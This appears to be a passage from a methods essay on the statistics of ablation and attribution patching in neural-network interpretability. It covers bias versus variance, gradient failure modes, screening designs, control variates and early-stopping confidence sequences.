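Let $\mu$ be the true mean effect, and suppose the average of a cheap score over unlimited inputs would be $\mu + b$. The difference $b$ is the *bias*. With $n$ independent inputs, the average scatters around $\mu + b$ with variance $s^2/n$. The scatter is zero on average, so the cross term disappears when we square the total error:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat{\mu} - \mu)^2\bigr] = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

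More inputs reduce only the second term.

The invented head has a true mean effect of −0.3, and its exact effects have a standard deviation of 0.4. Its gradient scores have a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so their bias is 0.1. The table gives the root mean squared error of each method.

| Inputs | Exact ablation | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.120 |
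| 100 | 0.040 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.100 |

Exact ablation on 20 prompts is more accurate than the gradient estimate on 1,000. The two experiments also take about the same computation if the researcher tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Exact ablation needs 20 × 145 = 2,900 forward passes. The gradient method needs 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward one, so the total is equivalent to about 3,000. (Zeroing needs no second input.)

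The gradient estimate's variance equals its squared bias at $n = s^2/b^2$, which is 9 inputs here. Adding more inputs can reduce the error only from 0.141 to 0.100, the limit set by the bias. With about 90 inputs, the error is within 5% of that limit. Exact ablation reaches the same accuracy with 16 inputs.

If the bias $b$ were smaller, at 0.03, exact ablation would need about 160 prompts to match the gradient estimate on 1,000. The compute needed for exact patching also grows with the number of components. Patching all 32,491 edges on just 20 prompts would take about 650,000 passes.

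Confidence intervals don't reveal the bias. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the gradient estimate would run from about −0.22 to −0.18, which is narrow but excludes the true value of −0.3. A bootstrap would give almost the same interval, since it resamples the same biased scores.

Zhang and Wang give an example from the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Over 50 prompts, one head that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.765, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th out of 144 instead of 7th. If the head's exact effect had a standard deviation across prompts of half its mean, exact patching on a single prompt would typically be off by 0.38, less than attribution patching's error of 0.59 over all 50.

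The errors left after averaging over prompts don't seem to cancel across components either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that they mostly had the same sign, which makes it possible to learn a correction. The bias is a problem for circuit discovery because it shrinks some components' effects by a much larger proportion than others, which can change their ranking.

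Exact patching can still do worse in practice. Mueller and colleagues scored circuits of several sizes by how far their behaviour was from the full model's, with 0 as the best score. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, exact edge patching scored 0.02 and ordinary attribution patching 0.03. In the larger Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching scored 0.49, attribution patching 0.16, and integrated gradients over the input 0.03. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it ran so slowly that they had to use fewer examples, and its variance then outweighed the other methods' bias.

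Small-sample noise can't fully explain exact patching's poor result in a model trained to contain a known circuit. Exact patching had an AUROC of 0.28 for identifying the right edges, while attribution patching had 0.73. Random scores give about 0.5 on average, and noise would move a good method's AUROC towards 0.5, not well below it. Mueller and colleagues also point out that scoring edges separately may poorly predict the effect of ablating many together.

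### How much the scores vary between inputs

Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of gradient scores for the edges of GPT-2 small often exceeded their mean, while the standard deviation of exact effects was about half their mean.

The number of inputs needed grows with the square of this ratio. To get a standard error of 10% of the mean, the researcher needs $(\text{ratio}/0.1)^2$ inputs. The ratio is also $1/|d|$, so the earlier power calculation gives the number of inputs needed to detect the effect at all.

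| Standard deviation ÷ mean | Inputs to detect the effect (80% power) | Inputs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 225 |

Méloux and colleagues report that the gradient scores generally had a lower standard deviation than the exact effects, and a lower mean. They conclude that gradients add substantial noise to the natural variation between inputs, but independent noise would have raised the standard deviation. A more natural reading is that the approximation shrinks the scores, and shrinks their mean more than their spread. If so, a researcher can easily run more inputs, but they will give a more precise estimate of a mean that is too small.

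Some studies average the absolute values of the scores so that positive and negative effects don't cancel, but this changes what they estimate. The invented head's ten effects have a mean of −0.3 but a mean absolute value of 0.38. If its true mean were zero and its effects were normally distributed with the same standard deviation of 0.4, the mean absolute value would approach 0.32 rather than zero as the researcher added prompts.

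### Why gradients miss effects

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify saturated attention as one of two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. An attention head divides its attention between tokens using weights that add up to 1. When one token already has nearly all the weight, a small change hardly affects the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. But replacing the activity with activity from another prompt can still move the attention to other tokens.

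If only one token's score varies, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-u})$. At $u = 6$ the weight is 0.998 and the slope is about 0.0025. If patching lowers $u$ to −2, the gradient predicts a drop of 0.02, but the actual drop is 0.88. If attention is saturated on every prompt, the method makes this error on all of them.

The second reason is that a component's direct effect on the output can partly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total falls to +0.01.

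Kramár and colleagues propose a fix for each problem. For saturated attention, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network, which adds less computation than two forward passes. For cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute scores, which takes one extra backward pass per layer. Two of the three worst misses that the second fix repaired had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Kramár and colleagues also provide a check for effects that remain hidden.

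Attribution patching can fail completely because of the output measure. Some studies use KL divergence to measure how far the patched model's predictions are from the clean model's. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the clean run is at the minimum, where every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching then gives every component a score of zero, however many inputs are used.

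Gradients can also overstate effects. On a docstring-completion task with a small model, Syed and colleagues found that attribution scores explained only 27% of the variation in exact scores ($R^2$ = 0.27). For some edges, the output changed quickly as the activity started moving towards its replacement value, then levelled off.

The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which does not support the paper's inference that the method makes effects look about twice as large as they are. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, which would give a slope of 0.52 even if the two sets of scores had equal spread. The scores were still good enough to recover known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, since finding a circuit only requires roughly separating important edges from unimportant ones.

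### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang add the next term of the approximation, which accounts for changes in the gradient along the way. If $\delta$ is the change in a component's activity and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activity, then

$$S \approx \nabla Y \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta.$$

If the second derivative for the invented head is −0.1, the extra term is ½ × (−0.1) × 4 = −0.2. The estimate becomes −0.8, which is closer to the exact value of −0.9.

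A large extra term relative to the first estimate also suggests that the score may be unreliable. Here the ratio is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, just above the 0.3 threshold Zhang and Wang use to flag scores. In three language models, they corrected only the flagged components.

| Model | Components flagged | Reduction in median error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9% | 23.9% |
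| Gemma-2-2B | 19.0% | 30.1% |

The reductions look modest partly because the median is a poor measure of this kind of correction. Even if all of the flagged 7.0% had errors above the median and the correction removed those errors entirely, the median would fall only to the old 43rd percentile. Correcting every attention head in the same models reduced the typical error by about 72–90%.

The warning also raises many false alarms. In a test on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, it flagged 40% of components. It caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but almost two-thirds of the components it flagged had smaller errors.

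It is less clear how much computation the correction saves. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head, and at that rate exact patching would take less computation. Their appendix describes a way to correct all heads together in two backward passes per prompt. But multiplying $H$ by the changes in all heads at once adds terms for interactions between heads, which patching one head alone doesn't include.

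On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, ordinary attribution patching had an error of 22.3% of the range of true effects for the five most important heads. One correction raised the error to 47.5%, because the change in activity was too large for the approximation. Splitting the change into five smaller steps lowered it to 18.0%. Integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. This error might have persisted because the heads did not move separately, each along its own path. If they had, the error should have approached zero as the number of steps grew.

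The bias may hardly matter for sparse-autoencoder features. In two layers of GPT-2 small, uncorrected attribution scores for about 2,500 features per layer correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 and 0.9999.

### When an exact ablation finds nothing

Even an exact ablation can show an effect close to zero on unlimited inputs if another component carries the same information as the ablated one or takes over its role. A null result therefore doesn't always mean that the sample was too small. A wide confidence interval suggests low power, while a narrow one around zero suggests that the mean effect of this ablation is small.

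*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* takes its combined ablations as evidence that Geneformer's features duplicate each other. For two features, it calculates

$$R_{AB} = \frac{|d_{AB}|}{|d_A| + |d_B|},$$

where $d_{AB}$ is the standardized effect of removing both. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway. The paper interprets values below 1 as redundancy, which deepens as more features are removed.

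But standardized effects don't add up, even when the underlying effects do. Suppose removing either of two features changes a later feature by $m$ on average, with a standard deviation of $s$, and the two changes are independent and additive. Removing both changes it by $2m$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The standardized effect $d$, the mean divided by the standard deviation, is then $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as for one feature, so its ratio to the sum of the two single effects is $\sqrt{2}/2 = 0.71$. For three features the ratio is $\sqrt{3}/3 = 0.58$. These ratios are close to the published values, even though the features in this example are not redundant.

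The objection holds if $d$ uses the standard deviation of the differences between clean and ablated runs. A pooled standard deviation would hardly change when the program removes another feature, so the ratios would be evidence of redundancy. Comparing the mean changes would avoid the problem, and the program's running totals already contain them. The study also found that removing a third feature after the other two often added very little, which is better evidence of redundancy if the third feature has a clear effect when removed alone.

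The evidence from language models is stronger. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts, in both directions. Each corrupted prompt used three different names, so no name was repeated. Write $Y(a)$ for the clean score, $Y(a')$ for the corrupted score, and $M$ for the head. The usual measurement corrupts the head in a clean run, and the reverse restores it in a corrupted run:

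$$\text{measured} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{pure} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

The difference between a head's measured effect and its pure effect is the *interaction*, which shows how much the head's effect depends on the rest of the network. A positive effect means the head helps the model. One head that copies the right name into the answer had a pure effect of +2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, so its measured effect was only +0.294. It ranked first by pure effect and twelfth by measured effect. More prompts would not have changed this, because the two rankings are based on different quantities.

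Ranking by pure effects misses other heads, namely those that detect repeated names. Their pure effects are almost zero because restoring one of them does little when the prompt contains no repetition and the heads it works with remain corrupted. The usual measurement put all nine heads of this kind and their helpers in the top 26, while the pure ranking put only one there.

The interaction depends on how much the corrupted prompt changes the network's activity and how nonlinearly the output responds to that change. When the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.919 for indirect-object prompts with the names swapped and 0.509 for those with three different names. Closely matched prompts therefore reduce the interaction, but they can hide components. With swapped names, the usual ranking would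 leave out four heads that the three-name prompts reveal.

The effects of ablating single heads also do not predict the effect of ablating a group. Ablating the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model while the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was ablated.

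Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that some backup heads became important only after other heads were removed. One head's effect rose from +0.05 in the intact model to +0.31 when they also ablated the main name-copying heads. If the standard deviation were 0.4 in both cases, a researcher would need about 500 prompts to detect the head's effect in the intact model, but only about 15 with the main heads ablated. Even 500 prompts on the intact model would only establish an effect of 0.05, and would not show that the head can take over when other heads are ablated.

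## Dividing a fixed budget between screening, checking and more inputs

A researcher with a fixed number of forward passes can combine exact ablation with gradient scores and vary the number of inputs per component. The best way to divide the passes depends on the study's goal.

### What the study has to show

Suppose a researcher has about 162,500 passes for studying layer 5 of Geneformer, twice as many as the exhaustive study used.

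A complete map needs an estimate for every feature, because readers will take a missing edge to mean no link. The researcher therefore has to spread the passes evenly, which gives each of the 4,065 features 40 cells, enough for an ordinary test to detect a $d$ of about 0.45.

Ranking the strongest features requires precise estimates only near the bottom of the list, where it is hard to tell which features belong. It makes sense to start with a quick screen to avoid wasting passes on features that are clearly too weak.

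To show that one particular weak effect exists, the researcher can ignore the other features. Detecting a $d$ of 0.05 takes about 3,140 cells, each with a clean run and an ablated run. That is about 6,280 passes, or less than 4% of the budget. If the researcher spent the whole budget on this one feature, they could detect a $d$ of about 0.01, but an effect that small would rarely matter.

### A two-stage design for Geneformer

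To find the strongest features, the researcher could ablate all 4,065 on 20 cells, keep the top tenth, and retest those on 200 new cells. The screen takes 4,065 × 20 = 81,300 ablated passes and the retest takes 406 × 200 = 81,200, or 162,500 in total. Testing every feature on 200 cells would take 813,000 passes. At the speed reported in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, the two stages would take about 35 hours and the full test about 177 hours.

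The screen ranks features by a single number, such as the $d$ of each feature's effect on one chosen output. If few features affect that output, noise sets the cutoff for the top tenth at an estimated $d$ of about 0.39. The table shows each design's probability of detecting an effect, calculated with the t-distribution. The retest uses a Bonferroni correction for 406 tests and the full test uses one for 4,065.

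| True $d$ | Passes the screen | Significant if retested | Found by the two-stage design | Found by testing all on 200 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 63% | 23% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 96% | 51% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 70% | over 99% | 69% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 83% | over 99.9% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 96% | over 99.9% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The two-stage design uses a fifth of the passes and still finds most effects of 0.6 or more. The screen loses almost half of the effects of 0.4, and the retest can't recover them. Both designs miss nearly all effects of 0.2. If many features have strong effects, they fill the top tenth and raise the cutoff, so the screen loses more of the weaker effects.

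Spending more on the screen helps a little. With 30 cells in the screen and a retest of only the top twentieth, the total is almost the same (162,550), but an effect of 0.5 passes the screen 75% of the time instead of 70%. However, the retest can then include only 203 features.

Rarely active features need different treatment, because a 20-cell screen would usually discard them. The researcher could first make clean runs on 1,000 cells, which takes only 1,000 passes, to see where each feature is active. A feature active in 2% of cells would be active in about 20 of the 1,000, and the screen could ablate it in those. The effect is exactly zero in all other cells, so multiplying the average effect in the active cells by 0.02 gives the mean effect over the whole population.

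Selecting individual edges for the retest would save almost no compute. One pass with a feature ablated shows its effect on every later feature, so the compute needed depends on how many features the researcher ablates. Only 8 of the 4,065 features in the exhaustive study had no edges, so retesting every reported edge would mean ablating the other 4,057 again.

### Why the retest needs new cells

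Retesting on the 20 old cells plus 180 new ones would still give biased results, because the screen kept features whose effects happened to look large in the old cells. If a feature with no effect passes the screen, an ordinary 5% test on the combined 200 cells gives a false positive about 9% of the time, compared with 5% on 200 new cells.

The researcher can safely combine the old and new cells by applying the Bonferroni correction for all 4,065 features instead of the 406 retested. The correction then also accounts for the selection of those 406, although the estimated effects remain somewhat too large.

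*ObserverBench* (2026) used separate data for each stage when choosing attention heads for a benchmark. It ranked 784 heads by how much more attention they gave to the correct value than to a distractor. It then ablated the top 32 one at a time on one set of prompts and used the lower ends of bootstrap intervals to select eight. On 256 other prompts, ablating those eight weakened the model's preference for the right answer much more than ablating matched control heads from the same layers. The result is convincing for the eight heads, but the study never ablated the 752 heads outside the top 32, so it would have missed any important head among them without the expected attention pattern.

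### Bounding what a gradient screen missed

Gradient scores take even less computation than a 20-cell screen when there are few outputs to measure. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes using gradients to screen components before interventions that need more computation. Kramár and colleagues set out such a procedure in 2024 with AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching. The procedure ranks all components by gradient score, then runs exact patching on them in that order until the researcher runs out of passes. Exact patching of every component can be impractical, since a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of a neuron and a token position.

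If a component's gradient score is too high, exact patching will reveal the mistake. If the score is too low, the researcher may never patch the component. Kramár and colleagues therefore provide a way to limit how large a missed effect could be:

1. Set aside the components with the highest gradient scores. Their examples set aside the top 1,024.
2. Draw a prompt pair at random and select each remaining component with a small probability $p$. Patch all the selected components in a single forward pass and record the change in the output. Repeat this many times.
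3. For each component, take the average change when the subset included it and subtract the average change when it did not. If the effects of components simply add up, this difference $D$ estimates the component's own effect.
4. Pick a threshold $\theta$ and test whether the component's true effect could be that large or larger. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - |D|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n_+ + s_-^2/n_-}},$$

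where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of subsets with and without the component, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations of the recorded changes. A large $t$ rules out an effect of size $\theta$.

5. Find the lowest $\theta$ that the test rules out for every remaining component. (The paper's appendix asks for the largest such threshold, which must be a slip, because any high enough threshold would pass.)

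The result is an upper confidence bound on the largest missed effect. It doesn't need a correction for multiple tests, because the bound has to hold for every component. If a component's true effect is $\theta$ or more, its own test at the 99% level wrongly rules that out at most 1% of the time, however many other components there are.

In an invented example, 10,000 components remain, $p$ = 0.03 and there are 10,000 passes, so each component is in about 300 subsets. If the recorded changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of $D$ is $0.5\sqrt{1/300 + 1/9{,}700}$, or 0.029. For a component with a difference of 0.02, the 99% bound is about 0.09. But the overall bound depends on the component with the highest bound. Even if no component had any effect, the largest of 10,000 differences would be about 4 standard errors from zero, and the overall bound would be about 0.19.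 Halving it would take four times as many passes.

Subsets are especially efficient for studying many prompts, because each pass can use a new prompt pair. Verifying 1,024 components exactly on all 120 pairs in the paper's indirect-object dataset would take 122,880 passes. Kramár and colleagues report that the subset check takes substantially less computation than exact verification. In one of their two examples, the bound revealed a large missed effect fairly early. The other example had no large missed effect, and the bound kept falling as the number of passes grew.

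The weak point is the assumption that effects add up. If pairs of components interact, the expected difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \text{own effect} + p \times (\text{sum of its interactions with the others}).$$

With $p$ = 0.03 and interactions that add up to 4, the error is 0.12, and extra passes don't reduce it. A smaller $p$ reduces it but means fewer subsets contain each component. Kramár and colleagues tried 0.01 and 0.03 after finding that larger values did worse. The bound also covers only the effect of patching a component by itself. A backup head that matters only after another head is disabled could still be missing from the list.

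Kramár and colleagues also describe a way to divide passes between screening and verification without using gradients, which works when there are many prompt pairs. The program patches every unverified component on one new prompt pair, ranks the components by their average effect so far, and verifies the top few on all pairs. It then repeats both steps. If there are $N$ components and $P$ prompt pairs, the program verifies $N/P$ components each time, so each step takes about $N$ passes at first. They found that gradient screening was still more efficient.

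### Learning a correction from a few exact runs

Exact measurements can also improve the scores of components that the researcher doesn't patch. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang et al., October 2026) develops this idea in a method called GUIDED-AP, which uses the fact that gradient errors tend to share a sign.

On one prompt, the method makes 256 exact measurements per layer. It sorts the neurons by the size of their gradient scores, divides them into eight equal groups, and patches eight neurons from each. It uses the median error of these 64 neurons as a correction for every unmeasured neuron. The other 192 measurements go to the neurons with the largest gradient scores.

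Suppose five sampled neurons have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40. Correcting by the median, 0.02, is sensible for a typical neuron, but correcting by the mean, 0.096, would make most scores worse. In the paper's comparison, the median gave better results than the mean in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks.

In the language model Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, GUIDED-AP reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same running time to verify the largest scores. The 64 neurons used to calculate the correction have to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the neurons with the largest scores instead, the error increased in eight of the nine cases and nearly doubled on Gemma's indirect-object task.

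The next table shows how long each method took to reach 1% error on Gemma. This error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects, averaged over prompts and layers.

| Task | GUIDED-AP error | GUIDED-AP, seconds per layer | Exact checks needed by verification alone | Verification, seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.94% | 2.08 | 2,416 | 16.37 |
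| Factual completion | 1.20% | 1.30 | 5,664 | 21.84 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.71% | 1.25 | 32 | 0.43 |

GUIDED-AP was 7.9 times faster on the indirect-object task but missed the target on factual completion. Verification was about three times faster on subject–verb agreement.

The 7.9-fold gain is not typical. The study set three error targets (0.5%, 1% and 2%) for each of the nine combinations, making 27 comparisons. GUIDED-AP met the target in 14 of them but was faster than verification in only one, the indirect-object result above. In the other 13 where it met the target, the uncorrected gradient scores were already accurate enough or needed at most 32 exact checks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GUIDED-AP, which always made 256 measurements even when fewer might have been enough.

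A second comparison, in the larger Qwen3-32B, is more favourable to GUIDED-AP. Verification took 5.9 to 14.7 times as long to reach the same error. But this comparison uses GUIDED-AP's own final error as the target, and rescoring with higher numerical precision lowered the smallest ratio to 2.6.

The method is most useful for producing a map with an accurate value for every component. It helps little with ranking, because both methods already found nearly all of the ten strongest neurons on Gemma.

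GUIDED-AP can also use measurements from earlier prompts, since the error for a given attention head tends to recur across prompts of the same task. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts and calculated the mean error of each measured head. They then added this mean error to the head's average gradient score on 100 new prompts. The correction reduced the error in the average effects by 75–79% in two models on factual completion, but increased it by 52% in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, on indirect objects. It produced no clear gain on subject–verb agreement.

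The failure is consistent with a problem in the calibration data. The program used gradient scores to choose which heads to patch on each prompt, and a head's errors on prompts where it scores highly may differ from its errors elsewhere. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues estimate that it would take between about 500 and 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as calibration used.

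### Control variates

If a researcher randomly chooses which inputs to measure exactly, they can use the gradient score as a *control variate* to make a correction without this bias. A control variate is a quantity that is easy to measure and correlates with the quantity of interest.

Let $Y$ be the exact effect on an input and $X$ the gradient score. The researcher calculates $X$ on $N$ inputs and also measures $Y$ on a random $n$ of them. The estimated mean effect is

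$$\hat\mu = \bar Y_n + \beta\,(\bar X_N - \bar X_n).$$

If the $n$ inputs have unusually high gradient scores, their exact effects are probably unusually high too, and the second term lowers the estimate. Both averages of $X$ have the same expected value, so the second term is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\beta$, even if the gradient scores are badly biased.

Let $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_X$ be the standard deviations across inputs, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. The variance is

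$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n} + \left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)\left(\beta^2\sigma_X^2 - 2\beta\rho\sigma_X\sigma_Y\right).$$

It is smallest when $\beta = \rho\sigma_Y/\sigma_X$, the slope of a regression of $Y$ on $X$. Substituting this value gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \sigma_Y^2\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right].$$

Exact measurements reduce the part of the variation that gradient scores can't predict, and extra gradient scores reduce the part that they can. If an exact measurement costs $c_Y$ and a gradient score costs $c_X$, the best division of a fixed budget has

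$$\frac{N}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}\cdot\frac{c_Y}{c_X}}.$$

This example uses the invented attention head again ($\sigma_Y$ = 0.4 and $\sigma_X$ = 0.3), with the earlier budget of 2,900 passes for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Exact ablation takes 145 passes per prompt, so on its own it can use 20 prompts and reaches a standard error of 0.089. Gradient scores take the equivalent of three passes per prompt. The table shows what a control variate achieves with the same budget if all the heads have the same correlation.

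| Correlation $\rho$ | Prompts with exact ablation | Prompts with gradient scores | Standard error | Exact prompts needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 96 | 0.084 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 17 | 145 | 0.073 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 241 | 0.051 | 62 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 483 | 0.025 | 249 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the best $\beta$ is 0.9 × 0.4/0.3 = 1.2, and the combined estimate is as precise as exact ablation on 62 prompts. The gradient scores aren't worth the passes they take if the correlation is below about 0.28.

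These figures are slightly optimistic because the researcher has to estimate $\beta$. With 15 exact prompts, this increases the first part of the variance by about 8%. Estimating $\beta$ from the same prompts can also introduce a small bias, which a separate pilot avoids.

The correlation has to be *across inputs* for one component. Published correlations are often across components, such as the 0.9996 for autoencoder features in GPT-2 small. A method can rank components almost perfectly and still poorly predict which prompts a given component matters most for. A small pilot with both measurements would show whether the correlation is high enough.

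Interpretability studies don't seem to have used control variates under that name. GUIDED-AP's correction of average effects is very similar, because adding the mean error to the average gradient score is the same as setting $\beta$ to 1. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, fixing $\beta$ at 1 raises the standard error only from 0.051 to 0.053. It would give a larger standard error than exact measurements alone if the correlation were below $\sigma_X/(2\sigma_Y)$, here 0.375. More importantly, GUIDED-AP doesn't choose its exact measurements at random, so its estimates aren't guaranteed to be unbiased.

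The method also helps only if the screening scores take little compute, so it wouldn't have helped the exhaustive Geneformer study, which had thousands of output measures.

### Stopping early when the effect is clear

A researcher can save passes by checking the results during the experiment and stopping once an effect is clear. But when the true effect is zero, about 14% of experiments with five equally spaced checks, each at the 5% level, will show a significant result at some point.

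The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of planned checks, so five checks would use 1% each. This is stricter than necessary, because later checks include all the earlier data. A correction that accounts for this overlap allows about 1.6% per check.

Suppose the researcher studying the invented head plans checks after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 prompts. If the true $d$ has a magnitude of 0.75, the first check is significant about three-quarters of the time, and the experiment can then stop at 20 prompts. The disadvantage appears when the effect is weak, because keeping 80% power requires a maximum sample about 23% larger than in an experiment with a single test at the end.

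Asiaee offers a method for researchers who don't want to plan their checks. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true mean with 95% probability. The researcher can therefore look after every input and stop at any time. One way to construct it is to give each sample size a share of the permitted error. With an overall error of $\delta$, the share for sample size $n$ is $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval extends on each side of the average by

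$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

After 2,000 inputs this is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same kind of interval with a sample size fixed in advance. Both intervals are wide because they allow for the most variable scores possible.

Asiaee's preferred version adapts to how much the scores vary. For each candidate mean $m$, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that $m is wrong. Each observation $B$ multiplies the money by $1 + \lambda(B - m)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If $m$ is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rejects any candidate for which the gambler reaches 20 units.

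Asiaee tested the method on circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the clean logit difference recovered by restoring the circuit's heads in a corrupted run. The largest circuit, with 13 heads, averaged 0.972. A constant bet of 0.5 against a candidate average of 0.90 multiplies the money by about 1.036 per prompt, so it reaches 20 after about 85 prompts. The actual method, which adjusts its bets as it goes, needed 102 prompts to show that the average was at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the simpler intervals. Showing that it was at least 0.95 took 357 prompts, because a candidate closer to the true value takes longer to reject.

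Tests that stop early still need a correction when many components are tested. To test 144 heads with an overall error rate of 5%, the gambler has to reach 2,880 units instead of 20. With constant bets, that takes about 2.7 times as many prompts.

These intervals require scores with known limits, so Asiaee sets recoveries below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This is mostly harmless for a circuit that restores 97% of the behaviour but can create a false effect for a weak component. If restoring a head moves the score by +0.1 on half the prompts and −0.1 on the other half, the adjustment changes its mean effect from 0 to 0.05. Asiaee mentions other confidence sequences for scores without fixed limits, which are better for weak effects.

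When ranking components, a researcher can stop testing each one as soon as its place is clear. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) did this in *Neuron Shapley* for filters, the components of image-recognition networks that detect visual patterns. They measured each filter's average contribution across many random sets of other active filters, which accounts for interactions. After each round, they calculated a confidence interval for every filter and continued testing only those whose intervals contained the value of the filter currently in 100th place.

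In a network with 2,976 filters, this took about a tenth as many samples as testing all the filters equally. Most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of around 100,000. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. The reduction was large because few filters mattered. In a larger network, Inception-v3, removing the top 20 of 17,216 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 random ones did not change it. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same stopping rule.

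The rule checks the intervals after every round, so they have to remain valid under repeated checks. Otherwise, a few unlucky early samples could permanently exclude an important component. The rule saves much less when many components have nearly equal effects around the cutoff, because the program has to keep testing all of them. Ghorbani and Zou allow a small error tolerance, so the program can stop without settling the order of filters that are practically tied.
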